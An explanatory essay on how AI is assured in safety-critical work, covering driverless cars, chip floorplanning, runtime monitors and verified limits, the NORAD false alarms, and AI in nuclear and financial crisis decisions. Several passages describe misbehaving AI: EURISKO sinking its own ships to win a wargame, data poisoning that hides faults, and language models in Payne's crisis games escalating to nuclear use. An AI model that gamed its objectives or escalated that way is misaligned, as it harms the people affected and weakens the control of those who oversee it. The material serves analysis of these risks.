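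Another objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal crash reports from several operators and found that 52 per cent of the driverless cars had nobody inside. Among the more severe crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. Excluding the empty cars raises the 28 per cent to 44 per cent, so they account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That seems to answer most of the objection, though some of the reduction in injuries probably comes from empty seats.

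Waymo also pools the results of every software version it has used, because separate figures for each version would contain too few crashes. The record is therefore better evidence about how the company develops and operates its cars than about the version now on the road. The record also could not have justified the first driverless trip. For that decision, Waymo relies on a safety case, which it completes before each release. A safety case is a structured argument supported by evidence from simulation and other tests.

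The published comparison covers only surface streets, but Waymo has since expanded onto freeways. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The incidents took place on 5 and 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

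Crash statistics would therefore have missed these failures. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars whose software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. The department said the November incidents happened despite the corrective action that followed. A developer who repairs a rare fault has to test the repair, which is hard when the situation seldom arises. The department could still respond usefully by barring the cars from freeways while letting them continue to drive on ordinary streets, where their record is good.

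### Chip design

Chip designers can use an AI system with a much worse failure rate, because they check its work before anyone manufactures anything.

A chip contains large blocks such as memories, called macros, and millions of small logic circuits, called standard cells. *Floorplanning* means deciding where the macros go. Other software then places the standard cells around them and routes the wires. A bad floorplan makes these later stages harder. As *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) explains, macros in the middle of the chip can block the wiring, which causes congestion, longer wires and late signals.

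*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes Google's AlphaChip as the first system to treat macro placement as a problem for reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding good results. AlphaChip places the macros one at a time and is trained to favour layouts with short wires and little congestion.

The complete design then goes through a set of checks called sign-off. A *design-rule check* compares every shape on the chip with the factory's rules, such as the minimum width of a wire or gap between two wires. *Static timing analysis* adds up the delays along each path through the circuit and flags any signal that would arrive too late. Because it examines the paths themselves, it does not depend on someone choosing the right test inputs.

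A *formal equivalence check* proves that the final circuit computes the same function as the description the engineers wrote. The checker treats both as logical formulas and looks for a proof that no input makes their outputs differ. Ordinary testing could not prove this because a circuit with 64 inputs has about 18 billion billion possible input patterns, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second.

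A bad floorplan usually wastes some computing time and perhaps a few days of an engineer's work. Even if nine out of ten proposals failed, designers could use the tenth, so they don't need a proven failure rate for the AI. They do need reliable checks, which are mostly conventional programs with a long record. The equivalence check, however, can't catch mistakes in the engineers' original description. If that description divides two numbers wrongly, a chip that passes the check will also divide them wrongly. But a floorplan only moves blocks around, so the AI has little opportunity to introduce such an error.

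Researchers disagree strongly about how good AlphaChip's layouts are. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI processors, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, and that AlphaChip's margin over human experts grew across the three generations. They also describe a blind internal comparison in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Google cannot publish the comparison in detail under its licences for those tools.

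Cheng and colleagues reimplemented the method in 2023 and questioned these claims. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, went further in a 2024 article, alleging cherry-picking, misreporting and probable contamination of the test data. Goldie and colleagues reply that Cheng's team never ran the method properly. They say the team skipped the pre-training in which AlphaChip practises on other chips, gathered experience with 26 parallel processes instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested on older chip technologies. They also say that *Nature*, which published the original paper, investigated Markov's concerns and upheld the work. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own paper, but by their account Markov had interests of his own, because he worked for Synopsys, which licenses competing tools, and was an undisclosed co-author of one of the papers he reviewed.

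The critics' later results are mixed. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) tested versions of Google's method that did not start from scratch. On a processor called Ariane, one version's signals were late by a total of 52 nanoseconds, close to the human layout's 47 and much better than a commercial tool's 197. On a larger design, BlackParrot, the same version had 1,487 nanoseconds of lateness, compared with the commercial tool's 356. It also needed 64 hours and eight graphics processors, while the commercial tool took 20 minutes and used none. The tests used older chip technologies, so they do not refute Google's claims about its own processors, but outsiders cannot confirm those claims either.

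Safety does not depend on who is right. If the critics are right, Google's chips are slower, use more power or cost more than they needed to, but they still had to pass sign-off. The *Updated Assessment* results include an example of how such checks catch problems. None of the layouts just mentioned, including the human one, met its timing target, and the engineers could see that from the analysis without making a chip.

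### Verified limits

The third approach is to limit what the main system can do, because nobody can fully verify it. Engineers often need this for learned controllers. The National Academies committee notes that reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers for complicated machines, but these may become unstable and cause crashes.

The best-known arrangement is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a runtime monitor that switches between them. The complex controller flies the aircraft while it stays well within the range of states from which the simple controller could recover. The monitor checks this repeatedly and switches to the simple controller if the complex controller's next command might take the aircraft outside that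 range.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet and is descending at 50 feet per second. Switching to the simple controller takes one second, in which the aircraft loses 50 feet. The simple controller can reduce the rate of descent by 10 feet per second every second, so levelling off takes five seconds and another 125 feet. The monitor therefore has to switch at 1,175 feet or higher. This calculation does not depend on the type of complex controller, so if it is a neural network, engineers do not need to understand the network to trust the limit.

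Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same idea in nuclear power. A reactor's protection system monitors a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and acts if they leave the safe region, without modelling everything that happens inside the core.

A monitor needs reliable measurements. Altitude is easy to measure, although Flight 447 showed that even basic instruments can fail together. A driverless car's monitor must detect whether the road ahead is clear and whether fog has taken the car outside its operating envelope. The National Academies committee points out that such a monitor may itself need machine learning, and it will then make errors too. It may also fail on the same images as the system it monitors.

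Engineers can sometimes verify the network itself. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It was originally a table that gave the best advice for each combination of distance, direction, speed and other variables. The table took up about 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network recommends one of five actions, such as a weak left turn, a strong right turn or no change of course.

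The networks could give bad advice in situations their designers had not tested. In a 2017 paper, Guy Katz and colleagues described Reluplex, a tool that can look for such errors without testing situations one by one. The user specifies a property, such as that the network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is a short distance ahead and approaching. Reluplex then either finds an input that breaks the property, which gives engineers a specific fault to repair, or proves that none exists. Katz and colleagues proved several properties and found counterexamples to others.

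A proof of this kind covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of trials could do. But the work grows very quickly with the size of the network. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 internal units that can each be on or off, so in the worst case the tool would have to consider 2^300 combinations. It can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but some proofs still took days. These networks have only about 13,000 weights each, while a large language model has billions. Researchers have since built faster tools, but the National Academies committee concluded that formal methods still do not scale to large, deep networks and that engineers therefore have to rely on testing.

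Networks that process images are hard to verify not only because of their size, but also because nobody knows how to write "this image contains a car" as a condition on millions of pixels. More computing power would not solve this second problem, because a property has to be stated before it can be proved. ACAS Xu avoids the problem because it takes only a handful of numbers as input, so an engineer can write "another aircraft is close and directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles. The proofs still assume that the inputs are correct, so they would not have helped with a faulty sensor like the one on the 737 MAX.

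### Where AI assurance can fail

Bloomfield and Rushby think AI assurance could go wrong if practitioners address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public. They say steps 6 and 7 of their eight are difficult for any learned system, because engineers do not know in detail how it will behave in a particular case. Steps 1 to 5 are also difficult for general-purpose models, because the developer does not know where customers will use them. The customer then has to do the hazard analysis, although the developer knows far more about the model.

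Bloomfield and Rushby were unimpressed by the company and government safety frameworks they examined, which relied on methods such as red teaming (testers trying to provoke bad behaviour) and further training to correct that behaviour. They compare using training as a safeguard to a fox guarding a henhouse, because it puts the protection inside the component that people have reason to doubt. They prefer a separate guard backed by much stronger evidence. They make a partial exception for "guaranteed safe" AI, a proposal to combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. But they object that it covers only three of their eight steps and leaves out hazard analysis and requirements validation, which they consider among the hardest and most likely to fail.

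They also warn against drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes an example from the NTSB's preliminary findings. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. An evaluation of the driving software alone might count the stop as a success, even though the whole system, including the remote assistant, failed.

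AI could still be used in critical systems under their argument, which suggests that each use should have its own evidence, covering its particular hazards and safeguards, and that a model's good results elsewhere cannot replace this evidence.

### What these tasks have in common

Four features make these tasks easier to justify than most, though no task has all of them to the same degree.

| Task | Repeatable conditions | Quick and clear feedback | Checkable output | Safe fallback |
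|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding altitude | The same manoeuvre on most flights | Within seconds | A second instrument shows any error | The crew takes over |
| Driving a taxi | Millions of miles a week | Immediate for crashes, poor for near misses | Little time to check before the car acts | The car slows down or stops |
| Placing blocks on a chip | Similar problems on every new chip | Usually within hours or days | Sign-off before manufacture | Engineers reject the layout |
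| Advising on collision avoidance | Encounters that a few numbers can describe | Within minutes | Proofs of selected properties | A simpler set of rules |

Strong evidence of one kind can partly make up for weak evidence of another. Nobody can check each of a driverless car's decisions in advance, but the cars drive enough miles for analysts to count the results. A chip designer may use a particular layout only once, which is too few uses for useful statistics, but sign-off checks the layout thoroughly. ACAS Xu could meet a rare encounter that no test included, but a proof may still cover it.

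Repeated testing has to include difficult conditions. Waymo's millions of miles on city streets did not prevent its trouble with freeway construction zones. Feedback has to show which errors matter, and crash counts miss a car that wrongly passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Any check on the system also has to be easier to trust than the system itself.

A fallback has to work in the same conditions that made the main system fail. Rejecting a chip layout is safe at any time, and stopping a car is safe in most places, though less so on a freeway. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so an autopilot needs a crew that can take over at once. On Flight 447, the ice that caused the autopilot to disconnect also left the pilots without reliable airspeed readings.

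## Why crisis decisions cannot be tested in the same way

Five obstacles make crisis decisions much harder to test than altitude hold, taxi driving or chip layout.

1. There are few past cases.
2. The cases differ in the respects that matter most.
3. Opponents or markets change their behaviour in response to the system.
4. People dispute the objectives, or set them only during the crisis.
5. Nobody finds out what the other choice would have led to.

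All five affect both nuclear warning and financial rescues. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a good place to start because a Senate inquiry and declassified memos record what the officers saw and did.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run by the United States and Canada, collected data from infrared satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine and from radars that track the missile itself. It sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of response. Duty officers first held a missile display conference to evaluate a signal. If they could not rule out a threat, more senior people joined them in a threat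 assessment conference. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president.

From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

| Date | Reason for the threat assessment conference |
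|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live warning system |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the area one of them might hit looked unusual |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into NORAD's messages |

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that engineers were using attack-simulation software to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow crossed into the regular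 warning display. Press reports had blamed someone for loading a training tape by mistake, which the paper calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. When SAC telephoned NORAD, the officers there had no sign of a launch. NORAD sent a constant stream of messages to keep its lines open. These messages had zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the error.

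Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the Pacific Command treated such a conference as a reason to launch its airborne command post, so another aircraft took off.

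Engineers added a software check for this error. The check missed the same fault on 6 June, when SAC's crews started their engines again, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people corrected the machine's error. The evidence supports this for false alarms. They also asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data, but they could not answer this from the record. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

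### Few cases, and no two alike

NORAD's staff could learn from thousands of sensor events, but none was an attack. If they had dismissed all 147 possible threats immediately and correctly, the 3/n rule would put their false-alarm rate at that stage below about 2 per cent, but it would give no bound on how often they would miss an attack.

In finance, Danielsson and Uthemann put the rate at one crisis year in 43 for a typical OECD country. At that rate, the pooled records of all 38 members would contain nearly one crisis year for every calendar year. But crises spread across borders, so many of these crisis years come from the 2008 crisis and provide far fewer independent trials than their number suggests.

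The cases that do exist are also poor guides to one another. The four threat assessment conferences had four different causes, so a system trained on the first three would have had no example of a faulty chip. A single difference between crises can reverse the right decision. Taxi journeys also differ, but most of the differences do not change what the driver should do, and the rest average out over millions of miles.

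Political tension is one such difference. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious dispute with Moscow. A training set would therefore have to record how tense relations were at the time, but sources disagree about that. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes tension in November 1979 as low, while the National Security Archive says relations had already deteriorated. Sources also disagree about when Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a night-time call reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive dated it to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

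Danielsson and Uthemann find the same three weaknesses behind every financial crisis: institutions borrow heavily, rush for safety when frightened, and cannot see who else is in trouble. The details differ each time. In 2008 the main channel was risky American mortgages that banks had packaged into complex securities, and regulators learned only afterwards which data they had needed. Solutions can also be new. In 1992 the Swedish central bank created the model of splitting a failing bank into a good bank and a bad one. An AI trained on earlier rescues might have invented the same model, but a tester who scored it against them could have marked it as an error.

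### Why most alarms would be false

Rarity causes trouble even for an excellent detector. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a real attack lies behind 1 in 100 million sensor events, that the detector catches practically every attack, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 harmless events. Over 100 million events, it would produce one true alarm and about 10,000 false ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is

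(1/100,000,000) ÷ (1/100,000,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 1/10,000

The detector classifies 99.99 per cent of events correctly, and yet almost every alarm it raises is false.

A second sensor makes alarms much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If a radar also gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 harmless events, both sensors would give one on only 1 in 100 million, and an alarm from both would have about an even chance of being real. The American system combined satellites with radars for this reason. But in November 1979 and June 1980, the false data entered in the computers and message circuits that served all the sensors. The officers regained the benefit of independent sensors by checking them directly.

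The answer also depends on the base rate of 1 in 100 million, which nobody can measure. If a political crisis made a real attack a thousand times more likely, 1 alarm in 11 would be real, even though the sensor and its output would be the same. An officer could choose between the two figures only by making a judgement about the opponent, which no test of the sensor can provide.

Financial warnings have a milder version of the problem. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of crisis years and gives a false warning in 10 per cent of calm ones. If a country has a crisis in one year out of 43, it would have 10 crisis years and 420 calm ones over 430 years. The model would give 9 correct warnings and 42 false ones, so fewer than one warning in five would be right. Danielsson and Uthemann add that acting on every warning would discourage risk-taking that the economy needs.

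### Opponents and markets that adapt

Banks and governments respond to the systems used to monitor them, whereas the weather does not change when an airline installs a new autopilot. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's decisions depend on the policies they live under, so a pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another (the *Lucas critique*).

For example, suppose past data show that guaranteeing deposits stops bank runs cheaply. An AI adviser learns this and recommends a guarantee every time. Bankers come to expect the guarantee and take bigger risks, so the next guarantee costs far more than past data would suggest. The data were accurate, but the new policy changed the behaviour they recorded.

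*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, applies the idea to regulation. A statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. If a regulator finds that banks with a lot of overnight borrowing fail more often, and penalises overnight borrowing, the banks can borrow for two nights instead, which improves the indicator without reducing the risk.

Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish two kinds of risk. Analysts can estimate *exogenous* risk from past prices, and AI does this very well. *Endogenous* risk comes from market participants reacting to one another, as when each bank sells assets to protect itself and drives prices down for the rest. This second kind is fully visible only under extreme stress. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems that react to one another to produce much the same panics as people do.

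Nuclear opponents watch each other in a similar way. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert on their warning systems and respond to it, which could start a chain reaction. An unnamed official could not promise that this would not happen.

Automation may also change an opponent's choices even when nothing has gone wrong. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz gave more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people controlled the strike, and others that an automated system did. According to a Bulgarian press report, Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, with automation the public were over 13 per cent more likely to believe Russia would use nuclear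 weapons, and the politicians were about 9 per cent more likely to support giving up Estonia's defence. The researchers call the effect moderate, and people may behave differently in a real crisis. But if installing a system changes what opponents do, cases from before it was installed are not representative tests of it.

### Disputed objectives and unknown alternatives

Testers can score an autopilot because everyone agrees that it should stay close to the selected altitude. SAC's decision to start its bombers' engines on 3 June is much harder to score. Hart and Goldwater call it prudent, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. But after the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter that such errors carried "a tremendous danger". A tester's score for the engine start could therefore depend on whether the tester cared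 more about saving the bombers or about not alarming Moscow. Even the American rule for alerting crews changed. Before June, SAC's duty officer had to alert them on any indication of attack, but afterwards he usually had to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data first.

In finance, people settle the objective during the crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann say that authorities can define it beforehand only in the most abstract terms, such as preventing the failure of systemically important institutions. An AI system cannot work out from such an objective which creditors should lose money or how much a government should spend. Ministers usually decide these questions in meetings with regulators, courts and banks, where people reveal information they had kept confidential.

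An AI can behave strangely when its instructions leave an objective unstated. In the 1980s an AI program called EURISKO beat all its human opponents in a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre, because nobody had told it that admirals don't do this. The organisers could change the rules for the next game after each of its victories, but a finance ministry may have no second crisis in which to correct its instructions. Danielsson and Uthemann found that ChatGPT answers sensibly when asked whether admirals may sink their own ships, but they point out that its training data probably included accounts of EURISKO.

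Even if everyone agreed on the objective, nobody would see what would have happened without a rescue. Successful warnings are especially hard to score, because a warning that prevents a crisis looks the same as a false alarm. Danielsson and Uthemann observe that an authority that saw a crisis coming would have acted to avoid it. The crises on record are therefore mostly the ones that surprised people.

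Nuclear warnings are easier to check, since officers soon learn whether missiles arrive. This shows whether the warning was right but not which response would have been best. Waiting for confirmation on 3 June would have done SAC no harm because the warning was false, but that is very little evidence of how much harm waiting would do in a real attack.

### The Mineiro and Scharre debate

The main question in a debate on 24 January 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was how far these obstacles apply when AI only helps people to decide. The motion was that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, spoke for it, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security spoke against it. Neither wanted AI to authorise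 a launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that it should not.

Mineiro argued that AI can give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, according to CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), so every minute computers save in classifying objects and working out flight paths gives the president one more. A missile from a nearby submarine leaves far less time. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Brzezinski's military assistant wrote after the false alarm of 3 October 1979 of wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". There seems to be time to save, since staff in military operations centres may still type in information by hand or relay it by telephone, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*.

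Scharre replied that there is no training data for nuclear war. A system might perform well for years in peacetime, earn its users' trust and then fail in the first real crisis. Developers of driverless cars avoid this by testing on the roads where the cars will be used and accepting some accidents. He added that opponents would try to fool the sensors or corrupt the training data, perhaps so well that the system appeared to work normally. Any extra minutes the system gave leaders would not help if they spent them wondering whether to believe it.

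Mineiro conceded the lack of data and gave no estimate of how many minutes AI would save. Faster analysis would have done little on 3 June 1980, when the officers struggled to find out which data were wrong. It might help more in a real attack, with hundreds of objects to track. Scharre's weakest claim was that AI cannot adapt to new situations, because later models handle unfamiliar problems much better than those of early 2025. But his point about data does not depend on it, since even a system that adapts well has no record in nuclear crises.

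Scharre and Mineiro disagreed less than the motion suggests. Scharre accepted AI for designing chips, flying aircraft and spotting mobile missile launchers. Mineiro doubted that AI should help draft a nuclear response, and wanted it used mostly in the early stages, when there is a lot of data to process. They disagreed mainly about the information leaders receive. Mineiro treated classifying an incoming threat as data processing, while Scharre thought the information itself might look different in a crisis.

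*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continues. The low priority fits Scharre's advice but may have other causes. The case for Mineiro's position remains open, because the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that early warning already uses semi-automated technology and that AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents information.

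The American military has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns that success there will encourage commanders to use AI to predict nuclear launches and disable missiles before launch. In the debate, Scharre called AI prediction of a surprise attack "a terrible application". The article relies on contracts, government documents and officers' statements, so it is better evidence of interest than of a working system. If the interest is real, it is an example of the false confidence Scharre described, because success in a conventional campaign does not test whether AI can predict a nuclear attack.

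### Splitting the decision into parts

The points Mineiro and Scharre agreed on suggest a compromise. Engineers could divide a crisis decision into parts, use AI for the parts they can test, and leave the rest to people.

| Part of the decision | How testers can score it | What may differ in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Known test launches and harmless heat sources | Many launches at once, decoys, damaged sensors |
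| Tracking a missile | Predicted path against radar data and point of impact | Unfamiliar flight paths, jamming |
| Routing messages | Message received against message sent | Overloaded or damaged lines |
| Translating a statement | Bilingual reviewers check it against the original | Deliberately ambiguous threats |
| Inferring intent | No known answers from nuclear attacks | Intentions that change from hour to hour |
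| Choosing a response | No agreed score and no view of the alternative | Leaders who change their objectives |

The first four parts can be tested in the ordinary way, at least for peacetime conditions. NORAD's satellites compared each heat signal with recordings of earlier Soviet launches, so testers had data from real launches as well as false alarms. The message circuit was even easier to check. After June 1980, NORAD added two safeguards that did not need AI: software to confirm that each message matched its input, and a screen that showed what NORAD was sending to the other command posts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) favours using AI for planning and predictive maintenance, while keeping human judgement for critical decisions. Maintenance predictions are easy to score because engineers can inspect the part.

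Finance has a similar split between tasks that can be checked and tasks that cannot. During the 2008 crisis, nobody could see the whole market for the failing securities. Software that matches records from different banks and adds up their exposures would fill some of that gap. Auditors could check its totals, but they could not check a forecast of whether the other banks will panic. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that in times of stress people might set the objectives while AI works out how to react. The AI would then have to deal with endogenous risk, the part of the problem that past data describe worst.

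A system can also fail when its main parts work. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that neither the sensors nor NORAD's main computer registered an attack in June 1980. The error arose in the small computer that turned the results into messages. The sensors and the main computer would have passed separate tests, so testers also have to examine the connections between parts.

That means testing the assembled system, which is itself risky. The false alarm of November 1979 came from a test, and the fault of 6 June recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases in March 1980. On 5 March, a radar being tested classified a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as a real warning. Staff recognised both errors at once,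 and in the second case all the users had known about the test for three days. That notice made the test safe but less realistic, because officers who know they are in a drill do not face the doubt that Petrov faced. NORAD opened a separate test facility that September, which removed the danger to the live system but did not make the tests more realistic.

Even a part that passes every test can mislead its users if conditions change. Suppose an AI system finds 95 per cent of mobile missile launchers in peacetime satellite images. In a crisis, the opponent moves half of its 20 launchers into forests, where the system finds only 40 per cent. It would then locate 13 or 14 of the 20. A planner who trusted the peacetime figure would conclude that the opponent had about 14 launchers and that the system had missed at most one, when it had missed six or seven. The system would only have recognised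 objects, the kind of task that Scharre accepts, but its output could persuade a leader that a first strike would succeed.

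## Whether simulated crises can replace missing data

There have been too few real crises to test an AI system, so developers might try simulating more. Pilots and reactor operators already train in simulators for failures they may never meet, and a computer can run thousands of simulated crises in a day. But a failure rate measured in a simulator applies to the real world only if the simulator behaves like the real world in the respects that matter. Engineers can check this for an aircraft or a reactor, but nobody has found a way to check whether a simulator matches how a state's leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis.

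### Why simulation works for aircraft and reactors

In a simulator, an airline crew can practise handling an engine fire several times in an afternoon, and reactor operators can practise responding to a loss of the water that cools the core. The instructor can change one detail at a time and see which changes lead to mistakes. Developers can test software the same way, using the simulator to supply the realistic inputs that Butler and Finelli's calculation for rarely used systems requires.

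Engineers first have to validate the simulator by comparing it with reality for the behaviour they want to study. Flight simulators reproduced ordinary flight accurately long before they could reproduce a full stall, because manufacturers had little data on how an airliner moves once its wings have stalled. A pilot who practised stalls in such a simulator might have learned the wrong response. In 2016 the FAA changed its rules to require better stall models in the simulators airlines use for stall training.

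Physical laws make validation much easier. Water and steam conserve mass and energy in an accident as in normal operation, so measurements from normal operation limit what a simulator can plausibly predict about an accident. Engineers can also run experiments. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, researchers in Idaho deliberately caused cooling failures in a small reactor called LOFT and compared the results with predictions from the computer programs used to analyse full-sized plants.

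Simulation can supply extreme events that nobody has observed. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to search for small changes in the starting conditions that would turn the storm west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012 before hitting the American coast. The resulting storm had a track like Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower, which usually means stronger winds. An emergency planner could use it to test an evacuation plan. But the method does not give the storm's probability, so even a large set of such storms would not be a representative test.

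A simulator also tests only the faults that people think to include. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX left out the sensor fault behind both crashes, so more runs of the same tests would not have revealed it.

### Opponents that designers have to invent

No physical law determines how a government responds to a threat, so someone who builds a simulated crisis has to decide how readily the opponent believes a warning, whether it retaliates, and what settlement it would accept. Driverless cars are an intermediate case. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes, it had to assume how other drivers would react, but it could compare its assumptions with recordings of a great many real drivers. Assumptions about a nuclear war can't be checked this way because there are no recordings of governments fighting one.

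These assumptions can determine the result. Suppose an AI adviser fails in 1 per cent of simulated crises when the opponent backs down under pressure, and in 60 per cent when the opponent retaliates. With enough runs, testers could measure both rates precisely. If one real opponent in ten retaliates, the adviser will fail in about 7 per cent of crises, and if half do, in about 30 per cent. Testers cannot learn the proportion of opponents who retaliate from the simulator, because it is one of the simulator's inputs.

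Military planners have traditionally used people to play the opponents in wargames, which Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, describe as a way to study human judgement under uncertainty and pressure. They argue that games played entirely by language models provide data about the models but very little about how a conflict between human governments would go. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, agree about the data but consider it worth having because governments will probably use such models to inform their decisions.

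A crisis game is useful for testing an AI adviser because it provides data on how the adviser behaves. But if another language model plays the enemy government, the adviser's success or failure also depends on how closely the second model resembles a real government, and nobody has validated that resemblance.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed recent experiment of this kind. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes games in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Payne used three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

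On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both players chose at the same time from 30 actions based on the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each action a number for scoring, but the models saw only written descriptions.

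| Value | Number of actions | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | 1 | Return to positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Diplomatic protest up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear alerts, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Limited or repeated use of nuclear weapons |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats to destroy the opponent's cities or launch a strategic strike |
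| 1,000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The player who chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. To represent accidents, the program moved a nuclear-level action up by one to three steps with a probability of 5 to 15 per cent. Only the player whose action had changed received notice of the accident, and no model ever passed this information to its opponent.

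The percentages below are the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Wins exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1,000 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
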